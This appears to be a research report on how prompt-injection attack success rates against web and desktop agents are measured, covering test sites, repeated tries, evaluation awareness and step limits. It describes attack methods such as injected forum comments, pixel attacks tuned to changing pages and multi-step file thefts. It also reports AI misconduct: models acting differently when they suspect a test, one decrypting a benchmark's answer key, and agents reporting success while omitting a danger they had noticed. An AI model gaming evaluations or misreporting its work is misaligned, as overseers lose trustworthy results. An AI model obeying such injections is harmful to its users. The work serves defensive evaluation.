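The fixed multi-step attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 30 of 576 cases, so hand-written text sometimes works on this model. But 27 of the 30 successes involved a database or a travel service. In the 56 web-browsing cases, every attack on GPT-5.4 failed, including Conartist's. This fits Saban's view that the model is better protected on web pages than elsewhere.

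Rong and colleagues also ran 24 cases from RedTeamCUA's forum, where the agent works from the screen. Conartist succeeded in 16 of them against Qwen3.5-Plus (66.67%) and in 4 against Claude Sonnet 5.5 (16.67%). With so few cases, the true rate for Sonnet 5.5 could be from about 5% to 37%.

Sonnet 5.5 resisted the injections, but it completed only 41.67% of its users' tasks overall, and none when the attack was explicit. A check outside the model examined each new screenshot and returned a refusal if it suspected an injection. An obvious injection therefore stopped the agent from working even though it failed to take over the agent. On a real forum, anyone who could post a comment might be able to stop an agent this way.

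### A task that makes the agent read the attack

An attack can also fail because the user's task gives the agent no reason to read the injected text. Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, found this weakness in WASP when they needed working attacks to test a defence. In the original task, the user asks the agent to comment on an issue (a software problem report) and tells it what to write, so the agent can post the comment without reading the description that contains the injection. The issue's default title also mentions a thief, which makes it look suspicious.

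Nikolić and colleagues kept 12 of the attacker's goals but made the agent read the description and choose between two comments based on its content. They gave the issues ordinary titles and, for nine of the goals, presented the injection as a note from the user. For the other three, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote the attack over up to five rounds, using the agent's reasoning from failed attempts.

They report that the original attacks no longer succeed against recent models, but give no rate. The strengthened versions succeeded in 17% (±8 percentage points) of cases against Claude Sonnet 4, or about two of the 12 goals. Utility under attack was still 97%, so in most cases the agent read the injection, ignored it and finished the user's task.

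The task, title and text all changed together, so the increase can't be attributed to any one of them. Cao and colleagues' email test is clearer evidence that the task matters, because Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted far more attacks when replying to the malicious emails than when summarising them. Requiring the agent to read the text is also realistic, since people often use agents to read something and decide what to do about it.

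Nikolić and colleagues describe their 17% as a lower bound, because a better-written attack might succeed more often. Any rate measured with a fixed set of attacks is also a lower bound, including a rate of zero.

### Pages with no attack text at all

A high rate doesn't always mean that the wording persuaded the agent. In *Harness Matters*, Wu and colleagues included pages that had the risky button or form field but no injected instruction or deceptive message. If an agent takes the unsafe action on such a page, attack text can't be the cause.

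| Harness and type of attack | Without attack text | With attack text |
|---|---|---|
| SeeAct, injected instructions | 50.00% | 49.37% |
| Browser Use with text input, deceptive pages | 41.27% | 36.30% |

In these two comparisons, the attack text did not make the attacks more successful. After inspecting the logs, Wu and colleagues suggest that phrases such as an order to ignore earlier instructions sometimes alerted the model. Without such phrases, the agent might treat the field as part of its task. For example, an agent choosing a course could enter a credit card number because the page had a box for it.

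The explanation is plausible, but it comes from reading logs rather than from an experiment that varied only the alarming phrases. Wu and colleagues also picked these examples because they were surprising, and a gap of less than one point could easily be chance.

The comparison still shows why a test needs a control page without attack text. Subtracting the rate on that page from the rate with attack text estimates how much the wording contributes, which for SeeAct is −0.63 percentage points. On its own, an attack success rate of 49.37% would suggest that injected text easily misleads the agent. The more basic problem is that the agent fills in or clicks things without checking whether the task requires them. Rewording the attack would reveal little about that problem, and training the model to refuse suspicious phrases would not fix it.

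### What happens when the attacker tries again

Let p be the chance that one try succeeds. If every try has the same chance and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

ASR(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The term (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k tries fail. For Claude Opus 5, p was 0.2% on Gray Swan's newer benchmark, so 15 independent tries should succeed at least once in 3.0% of cases. The measured rate was 2.0%, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks*, which reports results from Anthropic's system card for the model.

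Results for other Claude models are also lower than the values given by the formula. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 come from the technology news site VentureBeat's report on that model's system card.

| Model and test | One try | Several tries, measured | Several tries, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
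| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Same model and test | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

The formula overshoots because some cases are much easier to attack than others. Suppose one case in 30 is vulnerable, each try on it has a 6% chance of success, and the other 29 are safe. The average success rate is then 0.2% for one try and 2.0% for 15, which matches the published figures for Opus 5. After 100 tries it would be about 3.3%, because the attacker would have succeeded in nearly all the vulnerable cases, whereas the formula would give 18%. Other mixtures of easy and hard cases also fit the two published figures,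 so we can't work out from those figures what the rate would be after 100 tries.

In general, if case i has its own chance p_i, the rate after k tries is

ASR(k) = 1 − average of (1 − p_i)^k

This is never higher than what the simple formula gives with the average chance, and the two are equal only if k is 1 or every case is equally vulnerable.

An attacker who learns from earlier tries can instead raise the rate, because later tries are better. Conartist's results on Qwen3.5-Plus show signs of both effects. In the 576 tool-use cases, its success rate was 15.63% after one try, 22.40% after two and 32.12% after three. The second try succeeded in 8.0% of the cases still unsolved, and the third in 12.5%. We would expect the drop after the first try once the easy cases are gone, and the rise at the third suggests that the revisions helped. The total after three tries is still below the 39.9%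 that the simple formula predicts.

How many tries a real attacker gets depends on the attack. Thousands of agents may read a single forum comment. If each has a 0.2% chance of obeying it, 10,000 visits would produce about 20 victims. An attacker can also test many versions, perhaps a hundred, on a private copy of the site with the same model, and then post only one that works.

### Reading the rates in system cards

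A system card may report attack success as a share of tries or as a share of scenarios. In the scenario count, a scenario counts as a success even if the attacker fails 99 times before succeeding. In November 2025, Anthropic gave its browser attacker 100 tries per environment and reported that 13.8% of all attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 without safeguards. The later figure of 49.36% for the same model is a share of scenarios. The tests may have differed in other ways, but the change of unit alone could produce a gap of that size.

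The attacker also changes between tests. In the Opus 4.6 results, all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment failed. For the newer Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker from Gray Swan succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts at coding tasks without safeguards. We cannot tell from these two numbers alone whether Opus 4.8 is easier to attack or whether it faced a stronger attacker or different tasks.

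Comparisons within one card are more reliable. Gray Swan developed its newer benchmark with Anthropic and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, and all the models face attacks from the same collection of 1,130. After 15 tries, the attack success rate was 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, 2.6% for Claude Mythos 5, 5.5% for Opus 4.8, 5.9% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

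These rates combine results from 28 scenarios across coding, tool use and graphical interfaces, so they are not specific to computer use. In Anthropic's separate browser test, the attack success rate against Opus 5 without safeguards was 3.70%.

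## Copied websites, changing pages and agents that notice the test

An attack with the same wording and number of tries may work better or worse on a copied website than on the real one. A copy usually lacks other active users, ordinary advertisements and the site's real address, and its pages tend to look the same in every run. An agent may also realise that the site is a copy and act differently.

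### How researchers build test sites

One method is to install open-source software that does the same job as a well-known service. RedTeamCUA's chat program, for example, stands in for Slack. The agent can log in, search, post and upload files, but no moderator deletes the attacker's comment and nobody replies that its advice is dangerous.

It takes less work to use a saved screenshot as the background and add only the elements the test needs, such as AdaptiveVPI's pop-ups. The page looks right, but the search box, links and login button in the screenshot don't work.

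Researchers can also save a site's files and replay them. This keeps the original design, but *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) notes that saved copies of changing sites are always incomplete. An agent that leaves the expected route soon reaches pages that weren't saved.

Finally, a language model can write a new site from a description. Researchers can get many working sites this way, but the sites have no history or real customers.

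Missing advertisements matter most when the attack is an advertisement. In *DoomArena* (2025), the attacker buys a banner or pop-up on a copy of Reddit or of a shopping site. If the copy has no other advertisements, the agent never has to tell a hostile one from a harmless one. Missing logins can matter too. When newer models followed VPI-Bench's attacks to real services, the login pages stopped them. A copy without logins might have let them go further.

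Kara, Faisal and Nath note in *WAREX* that benchmark sites behave the same way every time, whereas real users face unreliable networks, server faults and site modifications. These conditions could make an attack fail, or make an unexpected message on a page seem more normal.

### Chrome's mirror dimension

A copy normally has a different address from the original, which the agent can see. Chrome's engineers found a way around this. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents*, an account from 2026, describes a synthetic version of the web where they test auto browse, the agent built into Chrome. A run goes as follows:

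1. The user's request names a site but gives no address. If the user wants a podcast episode from YouTube, the model works out that it should go there and enters YouTube's real address.
2. Chrome, running inside an isolated sandbox, tries to connect. The sandbox captures the connection before it reaches the internet.
3. The sandbox passes the connection to a local proxy, a program that answers in place of the real site.
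4. The proxy creates a security certificate for the address. Chrome would normally block an impostor like this, but the engineers have set up this copy of the browser to trust the proxy's certificates.
5. The proxy returns a synthetic site, which the agent uses under the real address.
6. Nothing the agent changed carries over, so the next run starts from the same clean state.

The engineers could have put all the synthetic sites under one test domain, but Google says that when it tried sending the agent to an obviously fake address, the agent easily came to suspect a test. Sites that seemed static or half-finished also made it suspicious. An agent that suspects a test may behave differently than it otherwise would.

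Google therefore uses a team of AI agents to build more convincing sites. A person defines what a user should be able to do, one agent writes the specification, and another writes the code. Critic agents then open the site in a browser, click through it and report faults. They check that accessibility labels and forms work, that the browser logs no errors, and that the layout fits different screen sizes. The builder fixes the faults and the critics check again, because fixes can introduce new problems.

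These checks can show that a site works properly, but not that an agent behaves on it as it would on the real one. Google doesn't report how often the model suspected a test at fake or real addresses, so we can't tell how much the proxy helps. A real address might even make the model more suspicious in some cases, because a model that knows what YouTube looks like could distrust a synthetic YouTube more than an invented video site.

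The main advantage of copied websites for security tests is that engineers can place injected content in text, images, accessibility labels or the tools that a site offers to agents, at any step of a task.

### Attacks on pages that change

A clean starting state makes runs comparable, but real pages rarely stay the same. Two searches for the same product may show the attacker's picture in different places, next to different products. In *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments* (September 2025), Zhang, Li and colleagues tested how much such changes affect attacks that alter the pixels of an uploaded picture.

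The attacker is an ordinary user who uploads something like a product photo. The altered pixels are supposed to make another user's agent go to an address the attacker chose. A program finds the alterations by repeatedly adjusting the picture and checking how the agent's model responds, and the study compares three ways of doing this:

- PGD adjusts the picture without any surrounding page.
- MIP uses 12 handmade screenshots in which the surroundings vary.
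- Chameleon, the study's own method, keeps generating new pages with the picture in different positions among different content. It also adjusts the picture to draw more of the model's attention.

The researchers built imitations of six sites: Amazon, Taobao, the social networks RedNote and Bilibili, and the music services NetEase Cloud Music and QQ Music. For each, they had a language model strip the real page down to a template, then filled the template with pictures and text collected from the site. Each site had 1,200 test cases, each with one screenshot and a user's request. An attack succeeded only if the agent's next action was exactly the command the attacker wanted. The table gives average attack success rates over the six sites, and the last column gives Chameleon's lowest and highest rates on any one site.

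| Agent's model | PGD | MIP | Chameleon | Chameleon, by site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO | 3.94% | 5.81% | 26.22% | 8.08% to 41.58% |
| OS-Atlas-Base-7B | 5.26% | 6.81% | 32.60% | 23.67% to 43.75% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 4.61% | 8.64% | 16.62% | 9.42% to 25.93% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 6.42% | 11.10% | 50.07% | 32.08% to 76.58% |

Most of Chameleon's advantage seems to come from the variety of its pages. Without the attention technique, it still succeeded in 28.04% of cases on OS-Atlas and 42.62% on LLaVA, about four times MIP's rates. When it kept the technique but used only 100 collected screenshots, the rates were 16.68% and 34.03%.

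A test on a fixed page can therefore overstate an attack tuned to that page, because the attack may fail when the surroundings change. It can also understate the threat, because that failure doesn't show that the agent is safe. On OS-Atlas, a tester who tried only PGD on changing pages would have measured a success rate of about 5%, while an attacker who prepared for the changes could reach 33%.

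The size of the first error is unknown. Zhang, Li and colleagues cite high rates for the older attacks on static pages, but they did not run the attacks on fixed and changing versions of the same pages. Chameleon also had an advantage, because its practice pages came from the same templates as the test pages. A real attacker could copy a site's template too, but might have to start again after a redesign.

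The results apply to small open models whose internals the attacker can examine. Pictures made for one model sometimes worked on a closely related one, with success rates of 14.11% and 19.17% in two examples, but none transferred between LLaVA and any of the other three models. The study is therefore weak evidence about leading commercial agents.

The imitation sites may also alter uploaded pictures less than real sites do. Many real sites shrink and compress uploads, which changes their pixels, but the researchers did not test how this affects the attack. They did test adding slight random noise, which cut Chameleon's success rate on RedNote from 60.75% to 11.84% for LLaVA and from 26.42% to 1.09% for OS-Atlas. The attack's pictures may also be easier to spot than the researchers suggest. They call the pixel changes imperceptible, but the maximum change is four times the maximum for the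 random noise, which they say visibly spoils a picture.

Written instructions probably depend less on their exact surroundings. In VPI-Bench, moving the malicious text within an inbox or chat had no consistent effect.

Pages can also change during a run. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) studied what agents do when information they have already read becomes outdated. In one set of tasks, the agent had to book a clinic appointment whose location changed after the agent first saw it. Claude Opus 5 booked correctly in 0 of 16 runs when the booking page gave no further information, in 2 of 16 when the page reminded it to check the source, and in 15 of 16 when the page showed the new location. In a second set, on insurance claims, Opus 5 checked again without help and succeeded in all 10 runs, while Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 1 of 10.

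These tasks contain no attacks, but the failures, which a fixed copy of the site would have hidden, suggest a weakness that could also affect security. If someone posts a warning under the malicious forum comment after an agent has read it, the agent will miss the warning unless it checks the page again.

Tests with changing pages are harder to run correctly. For example, the change may fail to happen or may make the task impossible. Kadu and colleagues therefore test each change with scripts before any agent runs, and also check that the scoring program distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour.

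### Task scores on live sites

Tests on live sites can also show whether benchmark scores overstate agents' ability. Ability affects security results because an agent that gets lost never reaches the attack. By early 2025, OpenAI and the developers of Browser Use had reported success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, a popular benchmark for web agents. Xue and colleagues then tested six agents on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live sites, and had people judge every run. OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks, and the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 56.3%. The other four agents, including Browser Use, completed between 28.0% and 30.7%.

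WebVoyager also uses live sites, so the drop doesn't show that agents do worse on live sites than on copies. Xue and colleagues give other reasons for it. WebVoyager covers only 15 sites, and many of its tasks are easy. A simple program that searched Google and opened a result solved 51% of a sample of them, compared with 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. WebVoyager's automatic judge also gave agents credit for things they had only claimed to do.

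The study does show that tasks go out of date quickly. When Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from the 2023 benchmark Mind2Web, 47% no longer worked or had outdated reference solutions. Even Online-Mind2Web leaves out part of the real web, because it excludes sites with strong bot protection.

The scores from 2025 are out of date. Claude Fable 5 reached 86.0% on the desktop benchmark OSWorld-Verified in August 2026, and Anthropic reported further gains in computer use for Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Those results can't be converted into Online-Mind2Web scores because the tasks differ, but 61% clearly should not be taken as the limit of current agents.

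### Recognising a test and recognising an attack

An agent may refuse to follow the forum comment because it recognises an attack, in which case it would probably refuse on a real forum too. If it refuses because it has noticed that the forum is a copy, it might obey the same comment in real use. An agent may also notice the attack or the copy without changing its behaviour.

Scoring rules need to distinguish between noticing an injection and acting on it. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for command-line agents, counts an agent as compromised only if the injected text influences its actions or decisions, not if the agent only notices, quotes or reasons about the text. Opus 4.6 recognised an attack when it identified the injection in 25 of its RedTeamCUA runs, but those runs do not show whether it also recognised that it was being tested.

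*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) lists several kinds of clue that can reveal a test: artificial details such as mock websites, familiarity with a known benchmark, and reasoning about why someone would make such a request. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, separates clues in the environment from clues in the task. Chrome's proxy removes a clue in the environment. Clues in the task may be unavoidable in injection tests, because a comment with an instruction to delete a system folder is unusual enough to suggest a test by itself.

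Researchers can ask a model whether a run looks like a test, or search its written reasoning for unprompted signs that it thought so. The two methods can give very different results. In the institute's tests of Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, an analysis by the policy think tank IAPS. A log with no mention of a test is therefore poor evidence that the model thought the situation was real. However, the gap does not prove that the model was hiding anything, since a question about tests may prompt a thought it would not otherwise have had.

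Newer models more often suspect that they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voice this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's behavioural audits, it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that these figures do not measure how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability and must be read together with its findings on test awareness. Both companies' findings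 come from general tests of model behaviour, so they can't be used to correct an attack success rate for browser agents.

*WARP*, by Li, Chew and colleagues, provides the most direct evidence on injections. It examined 4,608 runs by six leading models on four injection benchmarks, including DoomArena and WASP. When asked what a run was for, the models classed more than half of the runs on every benchmark as tests. On three of the four benchmarks, some models also mentioned a test without being asked. Telling the models outright that they were being evaluated lowered the attack success rate on DoomArena by 10.9 percentage points. A different message of the same length did not lower it, so the models reacted to the mention of a test and not just to the extra text.

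A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. DoomArena's overall attack success rate was 22.3%. Suppose that the models already suspected a test in half of the ordinary runs, that the message made them believe it in all of them, and that nothing else changed. The rate among suspicious runs would then be 22.3% − 10.9% = 11.4%. If x is the rate among the other runs,

0.5 × 11.4% + 0.5 × x = 22.3%

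which gives x = 33.2%. A benchmark result of 22% would then correspond to a rate of 33% for agents that suspected nothing.

This is only an illustration, because telling a model about a test is different from the model noticing it unprompted. The message may have made the models more careful. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) makes the same distinction about its own experiment, which tested whether agents' notes preserve the limits on what they may do. Telling models about the evaluation had mixed effects. In one comparison, it lowered the error rate by 1.59 percentage points on average, but the median effect was zero, and results for individual models ranged from 4.17 points worse to 9.72 points better. An agent that thinks nothing is real might also be more willing to take harmful actions, which would raise the measured attack success rate.

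Li and colleagues also built a more realistic benchmark of 50 tasks, where attacks on the same six models succeeded 80.7% of the time. The models suspected a test less often than they did on a version whose tasks hadn't been rewritten to be realistic. The increase over DoomArena's 22.3% can't all be attributed to this, because the new tasks are also harder and use adaptive attacks.

No published study appears to isolate how a model's own suspicion affects the success of injections against browser or desktop agents. Chrome's proxy would make such a study fairly easy. Researchers could serve the same page with the same injection at a real address and at an obviously fake one, then compare attack success rates and signs of suspicion.

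Testing on the live web would not remove every clue that an agent is being tested. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6, while searching the live web, treated a question's unusual structure as a possible sign of a test, identified the benchmark, and decrypted the answer key.

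## Step limits: what happens when the run is cut short

A step limit can change the measured attack success rate without changing the agent's decisions. For example, an agent may mistake a copied forum for a real one, believe a malicious comment and start trying to delete a folder, but the harness may stop the run before the folder is deleted. A test that scores only outcomes then counts the attack as failed. In real use, where there may be no ten-step limit, the same behaviour could delete the folder.

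### When an attack fits within the limit

Let b be the number of steps the agent needs to meet the injected content, m the number of further steps it needs to finish the harmful act, and L the step limit. An agent that adopts the instruction can complete the attack only if

b + m ≤ L

Suppose the agent meets the injection at step 6 (b = 6) and needs nine more steps to complete the attack (m = 9). With a limit of 10 steps, the harness stops the agent four steps into the attack, and the test scores the run as safe. With a limit of 50, the agent completes the attack at step 15, and the test scores the run as compromised.

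Small changes to the test alter the result:

| Invented case | Steps to meet the injection | Steps after that | Total | Limit of 10 | Limit of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at the beginning of the task | 6 | 9 | 15 | Safe | Compromised |
| Same attack, starts on the hostile page | 0 | 9 | 9 | Compromised | Compromised |
| Shorter attack | 6 | 3 | 9 | Compromised | Compromised |
| Agent first spends 5 steps on the user's task | 6 | 14 | 20 | Safe | Compromised |

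A low step limit therefore lowers the success rate mainly for long attacks. If a benchmark mixes single-command deletions with thefts that take a dozen steps, its average success rate under a ten-step limit mostly reflects the deletions.

The step limit affects the attempt rate less, because the agent starts the attack before step 10 in the first three rows. But if the agent needed 12 steps to find the page, a limit of 10 would prevent the attempt too.

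Once an attack has succeeded, raising the step limit can't change that result, as long as the test records the harmful act when it happens. A script that checks the machine only at the end of the run could miss a deletion if the agent later restored the file.

### The limits that researchers choose

Two further studies provide context for the step limits in security tests. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice harm that only becomes apparent when they combine facts from several screens. In one task, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for a client. The agent can read on one page that the hot tub is at 40 °C, and on another that the client is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. *Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures ability without attacks, comparing its own desktop interface with CUA Driver, an existing open-source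 one.

| Study | Step limit | Reason given | Length of tasks or runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues, starting on the hostile page | 10 | Cost | Agents could do the users' tasks in 10 steps when there was no attack |
| Saban | 10 to 15 | – | Multi-step tasks need 4 to 12 actions |
| *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* | 15 for Claude, 20 for open models | Claude costs more and is better at locating items on screen | – |
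| Zhou and colleagues | 40 | Well above the shortest route | Shortest route 10 to 12 steps, median run 11 to 12 |
| Liao and colleagues, starting at the beginning | 50 | – | – |
| Wang and colleagues, everyday desktop tasks | 100 | – | GPT-5.4 averaged 41 steps with CUA Driver |
| Nikolić and colleagues, utility tests | 120 | – | – |
| Wang and colleagues, long workflows | 500 | – | GPT-6 Astra averaged 85 to 94 steps |

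Cost is a serious constraint. GPT-6 Astra cost about $10 per task in Wang and colleagues' long workflows. At that price, testing a single agent on RedTeamCUA's 864 cases, with three runs each, would cost about $26,000.

Only Zhou and colleagues compare their step limit with a measured run length. The limit is more than three times the median run length, so it leaves room for detours.

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* compares agents with different step limits, giving its Claude agents a quarter fewer steps than the open models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful action in 73% of cases, while most of the agents did so in over 90%. Refusals probably explain most of the gap, since the open models never explicitly refused, but the lower step limit may explain some of it.

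Saban's limit is also low, but it is unlikely to be the main reason his attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed. Many of them would have counted as successful after a single action, such as opening a marked address. Sonnet 4.6 also completed every user task within the limit in the 24 runs that varied its standing instructions.

The default in Anthropic's sample code is also ten steps. Wang and colleagues ran the models in programs that people use, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, so their results give a rough idea of how long agents work when allowed more steps. On the long workflows, GPT-6 Astra averaged 38 to 48 minutes, depending on the interface. A limit of ten steps would have stopped it about a tenth of the way through an average run. These were benchmark tasks, and users' own tasks may be shorter or longer.

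### Thefts that agents attempted but never completed

Data thefts are the longest attacks in RedTeamCUA. The agent has to read a private file on the desktop and then pass its contents to the attacker through the website. In the table below, the first figure in each cell is the attempt rate and the second is the attack success rate. All runs started on the hostile page and were limited to ten steps.

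| Agent | File-sharing site | Forum | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% / 0% | 88% / 0% | 100% / 30% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43% / 0% | 50% / 0% | 97% / 8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50% / 0% | 45% / 0% | 88% / 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use version | 53% / 0% | 72% / 0% | 97% / 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 50% / 0% | 53% / 0% | 82% / 27% |
| Operator without checks | 49% / 0% | 22% / 0% | 73% / 22% |
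| Operator | 20% / 0% | 8% / 0% | 8% / 3% |

On the forum and the file-sharing site, no agent completed a theft in roughly 2,500 runs. Liao and colleagues attribute this to the agents' limited ability, since a theft takes several complex operations. They warn that more capable agents might succeed.

The ten-step limit could produce the same pattern. To steal a file through the forum, an agent that performs one action per step has to open a terminal, display the file, return to the browser, open a reply box, enter the contents and post them. That takes at least six steps, and the user's task requires additional ones. Some steps also accomplish nothing. For example, when the computer-use version of Claude asks for a new screenshot, the harness only pauses briefly, but still counts a step.

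Longer attacks also had lower completion rates. On the forum, the computer-use version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted 70% of the attacks on file integrity and completed 45%. It attempted 80% of the attacks on availability and completed 10%, and it attempted 72% of the thefts and completed none. Longer attacks are usually harder too, so either the step limit or the difficulty could explain the lower rates.

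Liao and colleagues use the step limit to explain another result. Under attack, the computer-use versions of Claude unexpectedly completed fewer of the users' tasks than the general-purpose versions. They concluded that the attacks had diverted the agents, which then often had too few steps left for the user's task. They acknowledge that the limit restricted what they could learn about utility under attack. The limit could also stop some attacks, because an agent with too few steps left to install a package may also have too few to finish a theft.

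If thefts use up the available steps, the agent should fail at the user's task more often during a theft than during a shorter attack. The utility figures in the next table, which show how often each agent completed the user's task on the file-sharing site, allow a partial check.

| Agent | During thefts | During attacks on integrity | During attacks on availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use version | 39% | 75% | 70% |
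| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Operator | 69% | 95% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 65% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98% | 99% | 85% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95% | 99% | 95% |

The first four agents show the expected drop, but the general-purpose versions of Claude do not. The step limit is a weaker explanation for why these versions never completed a theft, because they can put several actions into one step and almost always finished the user's task.

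On the forum, the computer-use version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed the user's task in every theft case. In 22 of the 60 cases, it also attempted the theft in all three runs, so at least 22 runs included both an attempted theft and a completed user task. This seems to be evidence against the step limit as the explanation, but the agent may have displayed the private file, installed the package in the same terminal and then reached the limit before returning to the forum.

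The 50-step runs cannot settle the question. They cover only the attacks that had worked best with ten steps, and no theft on these two sites had worked, so none was included. The runs support Liao and colleagues' explanation of the low utility, because whenever an attack on Operator or Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in these runs, the agent also completed the user's task.

A rate of exactly zero for every agent could also mean that something in the two sites or the scoring scripts made the thefts impossible to complete or detect. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could ask the agents to make the same file transfer as an ordinary task, once with 10 steps and once with 50. If the agents succeeded only with 50 steps, the limit would be the likely cause. If they failed both times, the cause would be their ability or the test.

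### The same limit affects agents unequally

Some agents use far more steps than others for the same work, so giving every agent the same step limit may not be fair. Wang and colleagues ran four models on 361 desktop tasks with a limit of 100 steps. The table shows how often each model reached the limit with CUA Driver.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Tasks stopped at 100 steps | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
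| Gemini 3.8 Flash | High | 148 | 41% |
| GPT-5.4 | Extra high | 29 | 8% |
| Grok 4.7 | Extra high | 27 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Low | 0 | 0% |

Opus 5.5 averaged only about six steps per task, judging by the reported change of 0.07 steps, or 1.17%, between the two interfaces. One reason is that it often combined actions, with 58% of its desktop-action calls in Wang and colleagues' own interface containing at least two, compared with 11% to 21% for the other models. The models' reasoning settings differed, so the table doesn't show how they would compare under equal conditions.

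Whether an attack fits within the step limit can depend on how many actions the agent takes in each step. One of RedTeamCUA's attacks tells the agent to open ten terminals. An agent that opens one terminal per step would use all ten steps, while an agent that writes a short script could finish in one.

The interface also affects how often an agent reaches the step limit. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached it on 148 tasks with CUA Driver but on only 93 with Wang and colleagues' interface, where its score was 67.57% rather than 54.67%. Most of the improvement came from tasks on which it had reached the limit with CUA Driver.

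The same effect could distort a security comparison. If an agent adopted an injected instruction in 60% of runs and the harness cut off 41% of those, its attack success rate would be 35% instead of 60%.

Zhou and colleagues ran a safety test in which GPT-6.1-sol, at high reasoning effort, carried out the harmful action in only 0.2% of runs but looped until it reached the 40-step limit in 93%. They attribute the low rate to unfinished runs rather than refusals. At low effort, the same model carried out the harmful action in 3.6% of runs and completed 83.6% of the harmless versions of the tasks.

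A higher limit might not change the result for an agent that keeps repeating the same actions, because it could still be repeating them at step 400. A test should therefore report how many runs reached the limit and whether the agent was still making progress when they did.

### More steps, more hostile pages

A longer run can also expose the agent to more injected content, and the formula for an attacker's repeated tries applies here too. If each hostile page has a 1% chance of compromising the agent and the outcomes are independent, the risk is about 10% after 10 such pages, 39% after 50 (1 − 0.99^50) and 63% after 100.

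The formula again overstates the risk if the outcomes are linked. In the extreme case, all 50 pages carry the same attack and an agent either always falls for it or never does, so the risk stays at 1%. Real risks probably lie between 1% and 39%, depending on how much the attacks differ.

Fifty hostile pages is also a large number for ordinary browsing. In the web archive that Khodayari and colleagues searched, about eight pages per million contained an injection. At that rate, an agent would have to open about six million pages to encounter 50 that contained one. An attacker who can email the user or post throughout a forum could expose the agent much more often.

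RedTeamCUA can't measure this effect because each of its sites has only one place for an injection. Raising the step limit gives the agent more time to find and finish that one attack, but doesn't expose it to any others.

### Time to notice and repair

More steps could also help the user. An agent might read a warning further down the thread, realise that it has deleted the wrong folder and restore it from a backup. During a long attack, it might also notice that the instructions are unrelated to its task and stop.

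However, an agent can't undo all damage. It can restore a folder if a copy exists, but it can't take back a file that the attacker has already downloaded. After a theft, extra steps help only by letting the agent tell the user.

Some evidence also suggests that agents rarely use the extra time in this way. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* found that safety training mostly took effect in the first few steps of a run. If that also holds for injections, an agent that meets one at step 60 may be less likely to stop than an agent that meets it at step 2. This evidence is indirect, because the study tested ordinary requests with harmful consequences rather than injections.

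An agent that notices a problem doesn't always stop, either. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-1017 wrote down the conflict between the facts in 81% to 87% of the runs in which it went on to take the harmful action, compared with 50% to 69% for the other reasoning models they examined. The agents then often reported success without mentioning the conflict. They had recognised the danger before the final step and had plenty of steps left, so a higher limit would not have helped.

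To measure repair, a test would have to record both whether the harmful act happened and whether its effects remained at the end. A single attack success rate combines the two.

### Plotting success against steps

Researchers could plot the share of runs in which the attack has succeeded by each step, rather than report the rate at only one limit. A single set of long runs is enough. An attack logged as succeeding at step 15 would have failed with a limit of 10 and succeeded with any limit of 15 or more.

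Suppose that an attack has succeeded in 12 of 100 runs by step 10, 31 by step 20, 44 by step 50 and 45 by step 100. The success rate barely rises after step 50, so a higher limit would probably add little. A test that stopped at step 10 would have reported a rate of 12%, with no sign that it was still rising steeply.

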